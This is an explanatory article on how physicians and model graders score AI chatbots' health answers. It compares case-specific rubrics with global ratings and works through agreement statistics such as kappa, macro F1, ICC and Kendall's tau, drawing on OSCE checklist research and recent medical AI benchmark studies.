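# Physician-written rubrics and overall ratings for grading AI health answers

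## Two ways to grade an AI health answer, and how agreement is measured

Many people now put health questions to AI chatbots, programs built on large language models that reply in ordinary prose. Researchers can't grade these replies with an answer key, as they would multiple-choice answers. Two replies can differ in wording, order and detail and both be medically right, and one reply can mix sound advice with a mistake. Someone, usually a physician, therefore has to read and judge each reply.

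Physicians can grade an AI health answer in two ways. A physician can list what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid, then check the answer against each item. The list is called a rubric, and each item is a criterion. Or the physician can read the whole answer and give it an overall rating, such as 4 on an ordered scale from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale), or read two answers and pick the better one. Writing rubrics takes a lot of physicians' time, which is worth it only if physicians then agree with each other more than they do on overall ratings, or if the scores follow medical correctness more closely.

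### One answer, graded twice

Take an invented case. A parent types: "My three-year-old has had a fever of 39 °C since last night. She is drinking and playing a bit. What should I do?" The chatbot's answer is friendly and clear. It lists the signs that call for urgent care, such as trouble breathing, a stiff neck or a child who is hard to wake. It recommends plenty to drink and explains that fever medicine is there for comfort. It ends by suggesting a cold bath to bring the temperature down. A physician has written four criteria for this question:

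| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Recommends fluids and explains what fever medicine is for | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Asks about other symptoms or recent illness | +3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a cold bath or cold sponging | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. The positive criteria add up to 18, so the score is 7/18, or 39%.

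An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, penalties included, divided by the sum of the positive points alone. Meeting a penalty criterion means the answer has that fault. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the best-known rubric benchmark, gives a longer example about a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. Four criteria carry +5, +7, +6 and +4 points, and two penalties carry −8 (for fabricated clinical information) and −2 (for an overly technical explanation). The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and neither penalty, so it scores 22/22. If it had also included fabricated clinical information, it would have scored 14/22, or 64%.

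A score can be negative because penalties count in the numerator but not the denominator. A reply to the parent that recommended only the cold bath would score −8/18, or −44%. Inspect Evals allows negative scores for single answers and clips only the average over many answers to between 0 and 1. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, uses the same formula multiplied by 100.

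A second physician carefully reads the same answer without the rubric and gives it 4 out of 5. She thinks the warning signs matter most, the answer includes them all, and its tone is right. She takes off one point for the cold bath, which she sees as an old household remedy. On a scale where a rating of 1 is 0% and 5 is 100%, her 4 is 75%, nearly double the rubric score.

The two physicians may agree on every fact. Without the −8, the rubric score would be 15/18, or 83%, so the whole gap comes from the weight of one criterion. The rubric's author fixed that weight before anyone read the answer, and anyone can look it up and dispute it. The second physician chose her weight in her head and might choose a different one another day. But a rubric covers only what its author foresaw. If the chatbot had also given a wrong dose of fever medicine, none of these four criteria would have covered it,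 but a physician giving an overall rating could have marked the answer down.

### Choices that are easy to confuse

Grading schemes differ in several respects, and the word "rubric" can refer to more than one kind. *Appropriate Criteria*, a review of studies of rubrics in higher education from 2005 to 2017, reserves the word for criteria that come with a description of each level of performance. By that definition, the table above is a weighted checklist, though work on medical AI mostly calls such lists rubrics.

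Both itemised and overall schemes come in case-specific versions, written for one conversation or patient, and general ones. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 22 patient questions about vascular disease and the period around surgery to five public chatbots, and two vascular surgeons scored the 110 answers with several instruments. DISCERN, an established questionnaire for patient information with totals from 16 to 80, is itemised and general, since the same items apply to any leaflet or answer. The Global Quality Scale, one rating from 1 to 5, is overall and general. The team's own Guideline Concordance Score, which they call a rubric, is a single judgement from 0 to 2. It is overall but case-specific, because the surgeons had notes on what the guidelines require for each question. Some benchmarks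 also use consensus criteria, which several physicians have approved and graders reuse across many conversations. These are itemised and fairly general.

Grading can also use either absolute scores or pairwise preferences, where the rater only says which of two answers is better. A preference carries less information, because one answer is preferred even if both are dangerous. Absolute scores can be turned into preferences by picking the higher score, but the scores can't be recovered from the preferences. Raters can still judge answers separately when they see them together. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), physicians saw five AI answers to each exam-style question on one screen and labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise.

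These distinctions matter when someone reports that rubrics beat overall ratings. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which has one of the cleaner designs, uses GPT-4.1 to grade each answer once by rubric and once on general quality, then correlates each set of scores with the average of two physicians' scores. Using the same grader for both methods removes a major confounder. But the rubric is both itemised and specific to the case, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of breaking the judgement into items from the effect of telling the grader what this particular patient needed.

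Writing the criteria and applying them are separate jobs, and a physician or a language model can do either. A model that applies criteria, or rates answers overall, is called a model grader. In *PanCanBench*, people curated the rubrics and GPT-5 applied them. To check GPT-5's grading, two oncology fellows independently graded 40 of the questions, with 424 criteria, and the team compared the fellows' agreement with each other to their agreement with the model. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and language models each wrote rubrics for the same cases. In the set-up that Inspect Evals describes, the model grader receives the whole conversation and one criterion, returns a verdict, and starts again with the next criterion, so one answer may take 10 to 20 separate calls.

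High agreement on applying a rubric is no evidence that two physicians would have written the same one. A physician who thinks the cold-bath problem is minor will still mark that criterion "met", because the answer plainly recommends a cold bath, but she would never have given it a weight of −8. A study that measures only whether physicians agree on which criteria are met will miss her disagreement with the rubric itself.

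### Percent agreement, kappa and macro F1

Suppose two physicians, A and B, judge the same 100 criteria. Both say "met" on 70 and both say "not met" on 8. They disagree on the other 22, with only A saying "met" on 11 and only B saying "met" on 11.

Percent agreement is (70 + 8)/100, or 78%, which sounds respectable. But each physician said "met" 81 times, and two people who tick "met" that often would agree on most criteria without reading anything. The chance that both say "met" is 0.81 × 0.81, the chance that both say "not met" is 0.19 × 0.19, and together that makes 0.69. Cohen's kappa subtracts this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

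kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.78 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.29.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The two physicians' kappa is a little over 0.25.

Macro F1 handles the same imbalance in another way. The F1 score for each label is twice the number of criteria on which both raters used that label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. This is 140/162, or 0.86, for "met" and 16/38, or 0.42, for "not met". Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.64. The rare label counts as much as the common one, which is why *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports macro F1 for its "met" and "not met" decisions.

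A reader who sees 0.29 in one paper and 0.64 in another may think the second pair of raters did far better. Here they are the same result. When both raters say "met" equally often, kappa is exactly twice macro F1 minus 1, so a macro F1 of 0.5 is chance level. The correspondence is looser when the raters' habits differ, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) accordingly describes macro F1's correction for chance as not strict. Some variations on the example, again with 100 criteria, show how the figures move:

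| Case | Both "met" | Both "not met" | Only A "met" | Only B "met" | Agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 78% | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Labels in balance | 39 | 39 | 11 | 11 | 78% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| All splits in one direction | 70 | 8 | 22 | 0 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| A says "met" every time | 81 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 81% | 0.00 | 0.45 |

In the bottom row, a rater who never reads the answers reaches 81% agreement, which is higher than the agreement between two physicians who do read them. Percent agreement alone is therefore nearly useless for rubrics on which most criteria are met.

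*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) points out that researchers use two formulas for macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the labels, as above. The other averages precision (the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of truly met criteria that the grader finds) across labels, then combines the two averages. With A as the reference, the row with all splits in one direction scores 0.74 under the second formula instead of 0.64. The two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5, and the second favours graders that lean strongly in one direction. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores.

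Real ratings show the same pattern. In a study by Philipp and colleagues, ten physicians all judged the same 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of labels on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612. The gap between percent agreement and kappa was widest for the two weakest models, whose answers were rarely correct. For Gemma 3 4B, one of those two, the physicians agreed on 89.1% of labels, with a kappa of 0.618. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, they agreed on only 82.9% of labels, but kappa was higher, at 0.656.

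Measured agreement also depends on whom the rater is compared with. When the same team compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, instead of with one colleague at a time, mean kappa rose from 0.612 to 0.709, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. This is slightly below the comparable physician figure of 0.709, but the difference is well within the uncertainty. Comparing it with 0.612 instead would wrongly make the model look better than a physician.

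### When nearly all scores are the same

The vascular and perioperative study is an extreme example of this. Before a senior surgeon settled the final scores, the two surgeons gave identical Guideline Concordance Scores to 108 of 110 answers (98.2%), but their weighted kappa was 0.491. Weighted kappa is the version of kappa for ordered scales, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the quadratic weights that Zhong and colleagues used, a two-step gap counts four times as much as a one-step gap.

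The final scores explain why kappa was low despite high agreement. Of the 110 answers, 107 received the maximum score of 2, three received a 1 and none received a 0. With scores this uniform, chance agreement is above 96%, which leaves less than four percentage points for agreement beyond chance, the part kappa measures. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

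The evidence for "moderate" agreement is thin because the published kappa depends on one answer in 110. That kappa results if both surgeons gave the top score to 107 answers, both gave a lower score to one, and they disagreed on two, with each giving the lower score once. If both had also given the top score to the answer they both scored lower, exact agreement would still be 98.2%, but kappa would drop to just below zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below 0 to 1.

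The same surgeons agreed exactly less often on the Global Quality Scale than on guideline concordance, for 93.6% of answers, but weighted kappa was higher, at 0.829. On a short check for visible authorship, sources, disclosures and dates, exact agreement was lower still, at 89.1%, and kappa was higher still, at 0.898. On guideline concordance, the surgeons had almost nothing to disagree about and so little chance to show that they could tell good answers from bad, which means the lower kappa is not evidence that they were worse at judging it. Geijer and colleagues advise reporting more than one statistic and warn that kappa values from different studies can be compared only very broadly.

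### ICC and Kendall's tau

Kappa suits labels and short scales. For scores that run over a range, such as rubric percentages or DISCERN totals, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Scores vary because the answers differ, because some raters are stricter than others, and because of noise. As a measure of reliability, the ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from the answers. The two surgeons' ICC for DISCERN was 0.940, so the other 6% of the variation came from differences between the surgeons and from noise. Some studies instead compute the share that comes from another source, such as the physician who did the grading. In that case a high value means that scores depend heavily on who graded the answers, so interpreting an ICC requires knowing which source it refers to.

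The ICC also has several versions. If one physician gives four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter colleague gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, their percent agreement is zero. The ICC for consistency, which ignores differences in strictness, is a perfect 1, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77. The ICC also depends on whether it describes a single rater or the average of several. If one physician's scores have an ICC of 0.50, the average of four comparable physicians' scores has an ICC of 0.80. Geijer and colleagues consider a reported ICC impossible to interpret unless the researchers specify these choices.

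Kendall's tau measures only how far two raters agree on the order of the answers. It is the number of pairs of answers they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ties need an adjustment, and a five-point scale produces many of them. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* uses each rubric to rank ten AI-written clinical notes per case, which makes 45 pairs. If two rubrics order 36 pairs alike and 9 the other way round, tau is 27/45, or 0.6. The lenient and the strict physician above have a tau of 1. That is enough to decide which of several AI systems writes better answers, but not whether any of those answers is fit to show to a patient, because the physicians would also need to agree on the minimum acceptable quality.

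### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, which is whether raters give the same score. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, and even perfect agreement can't establish it. A rubric that gave one point per hundred words would produce near-perfect kappas without measuring medical quality. As Geijer and colleagues note, testing validity requires a reference standard outside the ratings. Their own field, the grading of image quality, often has none. For health answers, the standard could be a known diagnosis or errors that researchers planted.

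A model grader with a steady bias can return the same verdict every time and be wrong in the same direction each time. For example, Philipp and colleagues compared five models' verdicts on their own answers with the verdicts of unrelated models on the same answers. Four of the five favoured their own answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points.

Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, scores with a reliability of 0.49 cannot correlate above 0.70 (the square root of 0.49) with any other measure, including correctness. But a rubric may gain its reliability by narrowing what graders look at. In the fever example, two graders could agree on all four criteria while the wrong dose went unmarked. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, surgeons gave nearly every answer top marks for guideline concordance and almost never differed. The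 team still declines to call the answers safe or clinically sufficient, since a three-step score can fail to show that a broadly correct answer leaves out the threshold at which the patient should act.

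## Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

Decades before chatbots, medical schools had to choose between itemised and overall grading of how students handle patients. Most of their evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE).

In the older "long case" examination, a student spent 30 to 45 minutes with one real patient, often with no examiner watching, and then answered whatever questions the examiners thought of. The next student might get an easier patient. In 1972, Ronald Harden ran the first OSCE, in Dundee, to remove this luck. According to *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013), a guide for medical teachers, his students moved around a hospital ward through 18 test stations and two rest stations. They had four and a half minutes at each station and 30 seconds to reach the next, so the circuit took 100 minutes.

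At a typical station today, the student reads a short instruction, such as "This woman is short of breath. Take a history." An actor trained to play the patient answers the student's questions while an examiner watches and scores. Every student meets the same patient with the same story. Other stations use a plastic model or a test result instead of an actor.

The examiner can score the station with a checklist, ticking each action the student performs, such as asking when the breathlessness began or asking about chest pain. The checklist is a rubric with yes/no criteria, often worth one point each. The examiner can instead use a global rating scale to rate the whole performance, or a few broad qualities such as organisation or rapport, from poor to excellent. Many schools use both at the same station.

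### Surgeons rating surgeons

The study that researchers usually cite in favour of global ratings is *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (Regehr, MacRae and colleagues, 1998), which tested 53 general surgery residents, doctors with one to six years of specialist training. Each resident performed operative procedures on bench models at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons marked the residents at every station. One filled in a checklist for that procedure and then a global rating scale, while the other used only the global scale.

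The team measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the residents who do well at one station also do well at the others. Alpha was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the global ratings alone. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, the checklist examination would have needed about 12 stations instead of eight to reach 0.85, and about 17 to reach 0.89.

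The team tested validity by measuring how well the scores predicted a resident's level of training, assuming that more senior residents operate better. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in training level, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. The results were very similar when the team used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations. Filling in a checklist first did not make the global ratings more reliable or valid. Regehr and colleagues concluded that expert examiners should use global ratings for examinations that count toward a candidate's result.

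The study is good evidence about surgeons scoring technical skill. But alpha across stations does not measure whether two surgeons agree about the same performance, which is what people usually mean by a reliable grading method.

In most comparisons, the examiner who gives the global rating has just completed a checklist, which may influence the rating. *The risks of thoroughness* (1996) avoided this by scoring 39 medical students with checklists and another 57 with only one global rating per station, at the same eight stations. The two methods had the same agreement between raters and the same consistency between stations, and their scores had similar correlations with a multiple-choice test. The paper suggests that global ratings may be more valid, but this suggestion comes from its discussion of validity, since the measured results were about equal.

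### What 45 studies found together

Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, collected 45 studies that used both methods to assess health professionals in simulations. The studies covered 1,819 trainees, mostly in surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation and anaesthesia. The checklists had 19 items on average and the global scales had six, so "global" seldom meant a single number. The pooled reliabilities depend heavily on which kind of reliability is meant:

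| What the figure compares | Checklists | Global rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters scoring the same performance | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| The same trainee at different stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Different items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well under both methods, and slightly better with checklists. This contradicts the older view that checklists only look objective. Global scales did better in the other two rows, but part of that advantage may come from how the forms are built. Nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale at every station but a different checklist for each task. Ilgen and colleagues suspect that this lowered the checklists' consistency between stations.

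The bottom row is even weaker evidence. The checklist figure comes from four studies, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.84. It is also unclear whether a high value is good. A checklist covers separate actions, so a trainee who washes his hands may still forget to check a pulse. If six broad ratings almost always move together, the trainee may be equally good at all six things, or the examiner may have based all six ratings on one overall impression.

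Checklist scores and global ratings had a correlation of 0.76, so each accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. The correlation would probably be lower if different examiners had filled in the two forms, because the same person filled in both in 39 of the 45 studies. The two methods usually separated junior from senior trainees equally well, and when one did better, it was usually the global rating.

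Individual studies vary widely around these averages. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 residents at the end of a two-week course, eight raters re-scored videos of 22 residents. The intraclass correlation for the checklists was 0.30 for whether actions were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely. Checklist scores correlated only weakly (0.19) with overall ratings of the same residents. By contrast, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, a study of simulated emergencies in children, reports agreement between raters above 0.9 for both checklists and overall ratings, and attributes this to careful design and rater training. How well a checklist is written and tested seems to matter more than the choice between a checklist and an overall rating.

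### How a checklist can mark down the better doctor

Suppose the woman who is short of breath has a blood clot in her lung. The station's checklist has 20 questions worth one point each. A careful student works through the standard list, including smoking, pets, occupation and family history, and asks 16 of the questions, but never asks about a swollen leg or a recent long flight. An experienced physician hears that the breathlessness came on suddenly, suspects a clot, asks nine well-chosen questions and sends the patient for a scan. The student scores 80% and the physician 45%.

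The checklist has two faults that produce this result. It gives credit for every question asked, whether or not the answer could change the diagnosis, so it rewards thoroughness over judgement. It also gives a question about pets the same weight as one about a swollen leg. Unequal weights can correct the second fault if the person who sets them knows which items matter. They only partly correct the first, because the physician still loses points for every question she rightly skips.

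Checklist authors haven't always had good grounds for their items, either. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* cites a review of 29 papers on developing these examinations. Only 41% of the papers described how the checklist was developed, and only three reported using published evidence.

The best-known version of the complaint is the title of a 1999 paper by Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Several of the same researchers then studied what experts do differently. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues filmed 14 students, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians interviewing actors, and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the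 physicians said. Much of the rest was summaries, explanations and expressions of empathy, which earn no credit on a checklist that counts questions. But the differences between the groups were subtle, and only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly.

Wood and Pugh later tested how generally checklists miss expertise, noting that the claim rested mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They compared checklist scores and ratings for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years across 27 stations. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. Checklists can therefore miss expertise, but they rarely did in internal medicine, and psychiatric interviews may be an unusually hard case.

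Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, examined a station at which 230 fourth-year students received both a checklist score and an overall grade from the examiner. The two methods disagreed on 35 students (15.2%). Of these, 26 passed on the checklist but got a "borderline" grade from the examiner, and nine got a clear pass from the examiner but failed on the checklist. Pell and colleagues say that such a pattern often arises when examiners notice unsafe or unprofessional behaviour for which the checklist has no item. No student whom the examiner clearly failed passed on the checklist.

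The school uses the examiners' overall judgement to set the checklist's pass mark at this station. It fits a line through all the students' checklist scores and global grades, and the pass mark is the checklist score that the line gives for a "borderline" grade.

### What global ratings ask of the examiner

The case for global ratings depends on examiners being able to recognise good practice. In *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of examiner bias, Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017) report that trained non-physician examiners agree well with physicians on checklists but misclassify up to 25% of students on pass/fail decisions, which need an overall judgement. These examiners may not see why a good student asks a question that rules out a rival diagnosis.

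Physicians have biases too, such as the halo effect, in which one good quality or a good first impression raises the scores for everything else. This may be why the physician in the fever example, who liked the chatbot's tone, criticized the cold bath so mildly. The effect can make a rating scale look more reliable than it is, because the ratings for different qualities become more alike.

It is less clear how often this happens. *Rater Errors in a Clinical Skills Assessment of Medical Students* (2007) describes 17 actors who played patients and rated 173 students on six skills. Only one actor showed a halo effect. Differences in strictness were statistically significant, four actors rated inconsistently, and four gave nearly everyone high scores. In the experiments in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, raters' first impressions correlated moderately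 with their final scores, but raters changed their minds when a performance got better or worse.

Differences in examiners' strictness may be the bigger problem. Chong and colleagues cite studies in which these differences explained 29% and even 45% of the variation in scores. They also describe a contrast effect, in which an average student scores lower after a run of good ones. A checklist doesn't fully prevent this, since the effect appears both when examiners score specific behaviours and when they give global ratings.

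### How much of this applies to AI text

Physicians who grade AI answers work under some of the same conditions as medical examiners. They have the medical knowledge that global ratings depend on, they can be strict or lenient, and they choose between a checklist written for one case and a broad scale that fits every case. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* that the broad scales borrowed from OSCEs miss too much of what a particular case requires.

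Ilgen and colleagues warn that many studies deliberately chose trainees at different levels, which makes differences easy to see and can artificially raise reliability. Chatbots' answers can be much closer in quality, as the vascular surgery study showed, so agreement of around 0.8 is too optimistic a forecast for either method.

The global scales' greater consistency between stations also matters less for a benchmark. It helps an examiner who has only eight stations to judge a student, but a benchmark with hundreds of conversations can average out differences between cases, whichever method it uses.

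Nearly all the studies in the Ilgen review concern technical tasks, and the reviewers caution that their findings may not apply to cognitive ones. A surgeon watching a resident tie a knot can see whether it holds, but a physician reading a fluent AI answer has to stop and check the dose, because a wrong one looks just like a right one. This could make halo effects a greater danger in grading AI text and a criterion about the dose more useful, but studies of technical tasks can't establish that.

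The argument about expertise is also weaker for chatbot advice. An OSCE assesses a person, and an expert who skips a question may already know the answer. A parent who reads a chatbot's advice has only the text, so a warning sign it leaves out cannot help her, even if the chatbot could have listed it. Marking down the omission is therefore fairer here than in an OSCE, although the objection that checklists penalize experts for skipping questions still applies when a chatbot takes a history.

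A student with five minutes at a station has to choose what to ask, and the examiner sees that choice. A chatbot, by contrast, can easily mention every possible cause and precaution in one long answer and collect most of the positive points, unless the rubric also deducts points for burying the important advice.

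## Physicians' overall ratings and preferences for AI answers

When physicians rate AI answers as a whole, their agreement ranges from little better than chance to higher than in most medical examinations. Early studies couldn't measure this agreement. For *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), the paper on Google's medical model Med-PaLM, nine clinicians rated answers to 140 consumer questions on several broad qualities. Using nine clinicians kept one person's habits from deciding the result, but only one clinician rated each answer, so there were no ratings of the same answer to compare. In later studies, several physicians rated every answer.

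### How many raters a reliable score needs

Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, asked German patient organisations for the questions that matter most to people with lupus and three related diseases. They put the 80 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and saved Google Search's AI overview for each one. Five rheumatologists ranked the four answers to each question from best to worst and rated every answer from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate) for medical correctness, empathy and comprehensibility. The rheumatologists did not know which system had written each answer and had no training in using the scales.

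The ICC for a single physician was 0.109, so only about 11% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the answers. The paper does not break this figure down by quality. Patients who rated the answers about their own disease agreed with each other about as poorly, with single-rater ICCs from 0.068 to 0.204.

Averaging helps, because one physician's quirks partly cancel another's. If a single rater has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k raters:

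R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For five rheumatologists this is (5 × 0.109) / (1 + 4 × 0.109) = 0.545 / 1.436, or 0.38. Kremer and colleagues report 0.379, which is the same apart from rounding. Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters that a chosen reliability requires. For 0.8, which is roughly the agreement between examiners in the medical simulation studies,

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) = (0.8 × 0.891) / (0.109 × 0.2) ≈ 32.7

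so the study would have needed 33 rheumatologists instead of five.

| Number of raters | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The confidence interval for the single-rater figure is 0.091 to 0.129, so the number of raters required could be anywhere from about 27 to 40. The four systems produced 312 answers, since Google gave none for eight questions, and having 33 raters read them all would have taken more than 10,000 readings. Adding raters would also average out only their disagreements, not a mistaken belief that most rheumatologists share.

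Even so, the five physicians ranked Gemini first for 63% of the questions and Google last for 57%. The ICC describes how well a rating separates one answer from another, while these percentages pool 400 rankings (five physicians and 80 questions). A small, steady difference between systems can show up in that many rankings even if each one is mostly noise. The ranking also forced physicians to choose when all four answers were good, as they usually were. The average correctness rating for each disease and system was between 1.23 and 1.98. Developers can use ratings like these to see which system physicians tend to prefer, but not to reliably identify which of the 312 answers were bad.

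### Nine physicians and 150 discharge notes

A discharge note tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) used five model set-ups to write notes for 30 cases from a Swiss hospital, 150 in total. Nine physicians rated every note from 1 to 5 on nine broad qualities, such as accuracy, organisation and usefulness. Their agreement was low even though they were given written instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle any number of raters, was 0.326, with a confidence interval from 0.247 to 0.392. Although the form listed separate items, as a rubric does, each physician still had to decide what "thorough" meant for each patient.

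Burn and colleagues also calculated how often two physicians preferred the same note when comparing two. Each pair of physicians agreed between 62% and 74% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%. If either note is equally likely to win, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.24 to 0.48. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model grader that used the same nine qualities, agreed with the physicians 46% to 58% of the time (a kappa of −0.08 to 0.16), which is less than any two physicians agreed with each other.

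Burn and colleagues also report a Kendall's W of 0.009, which is hard to believe. Kendall's W measures how similarly several raters rank the same items, from 0 to 1, and nine physicians who ranked the notes at random would average about 1/9, or 0.11. A value far below that would mean that the physicians tended to contradict each other, but pairs of physicians agreed at least 62% of the time. The alpha and the pairwise percentages are safer measures of the physicians' agreement.

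*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on German hospital texts and found that they had similar trouble with pairwise choices. On discharge summaries, the models' chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.20 to 0.50, lower than when they scored single texts or checked them for errors. Showing the same two summaries in the opposite order changed 17% to 34% of a model's verdicts. In a case study, replacing the expert panel with a model changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons.

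### What MedHELM's two figures compare

An often quoted result seems to contradict this. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report that in *MedHELM*, a set of 35 medical benchmarks, a jury of models agreed with clinicians at an ICC of 0.47, "surpassing" the 0.43 between clinicians.

The jury consists of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rates a text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the average of the nine ratings. The software guide, CRFM's *MedHELM*, calls such qualities "rubric criteria", but they don't specify what a particular patient needs to know. Because all the ratings count equally, a text that all three models rate 1 for accuracy but 5 for completeness and clarity still scores 3.67.

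To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 texts on the same qualities, with at least two clinicians for each text. The two published figures then compare different things:

| ICC | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | The average of the clinicians who rated the text | The average of the three models |
| 0.43 | One clinician | One other clinician, averaged over all such pairs |

An average contains less noise than one person's rating, so the jury had an easier target than the clinicians did. A rough correction starts from the 0.43, which already describes the average of two raters and corresponds to about 0.27 for one clinician by the Spearman-Brown formula. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, a clinician compared with the average of two colleagues would then score about 0.50 by the formula that Bedi and colleagues used, slightly above the jury's 0.47.

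The sample is also too small to rank the jury above or below a clinician, since the confidence interval for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On 31 notes of doctor visits, the jury scored 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46. On 25 answers to patients' questions, the order reversed, with 0.63 for the jury and 0.52 for the clinicians. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is to a reference text, also "surpassed" the clinicians with an overall score of 0.44, but that does not show that it can judge medical answers better than a physician.

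A larger test found less agreement. In Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, six Rwandan clinicians and five model graders judged answers to 524 questions from community health workers. They scored the answers on 11 broad qualities adapted from the scheme for Med-PaLM 2. The best single model, Claude 4.1 Opus, gave scores equivalent to the clinicians' on four of the 11 qualities, and the best jury of models did so on five. The clinicians' alpha was 0.55, but this overstates their independent agreement because the two clinicians who rated each answer discussed any scores more than one point apart until the gap closed.

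### Why three specialists agreed

Physicians can agree closely without a rubric. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 25 questions about rare lymphatic disorders. Three specialists rated all 175 answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy alone. The ICC for a single rater was 0.852, nearly eight times the figure for the rheumatologists.

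Much of the gap could come from the answers rather than the physicians. Like kappa, an ICC falls when the answers are nearly all alike in quality, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose the errors in physicians' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, or a variance of 0.25. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the ICC is 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.25), or 0.85. If that standard deviation is only 0.175 points, the ICC is 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.25), or 0.11. The standard deviations are invented, but they give both published ICCs with no difference in the physicians' skill.

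The answers in the rare-disease study varied more in quality than those the rheumatologists saw. In the rare-disease study, the average score was 4.77 for GPT-4 and between 2.64 and 3.53 for the six other models, most of them small. Each of those six models' scores had a standard deviation of at least one point. The rheumatologists saw only answers from leading systems, and nearly all of those answers were good. A physician can easily tell a sound answer from one that gets the disease wrong, but has much more trouble ranking four sound answers.

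The narrower question probably helped as well. Zhao and colleagues defined accuracy for the specialists, including freedom from misinformation and consistency with current standards of care, and the specialists did not have to trade it against tone or length. The effect of the question is clearest when the same people rate the same answers on different qualities. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of eye-care questions, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident had a kappa of 0.664 for accuracy and 0.572 for completeness. To rate completeness, a physician has to decide what else the answer should have said, and two physicians may decide differently. But the gap is modest, and the two agreed on empathy (0.650) almost as well as on accuracy. Agreement varied more by question in the study by Pakull and colleagues. The experts' chance-corrected agreement was 0.93 on which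 of two discharge summaries a human had written, but only about 0.5 on which was more complete or more clinically useful.

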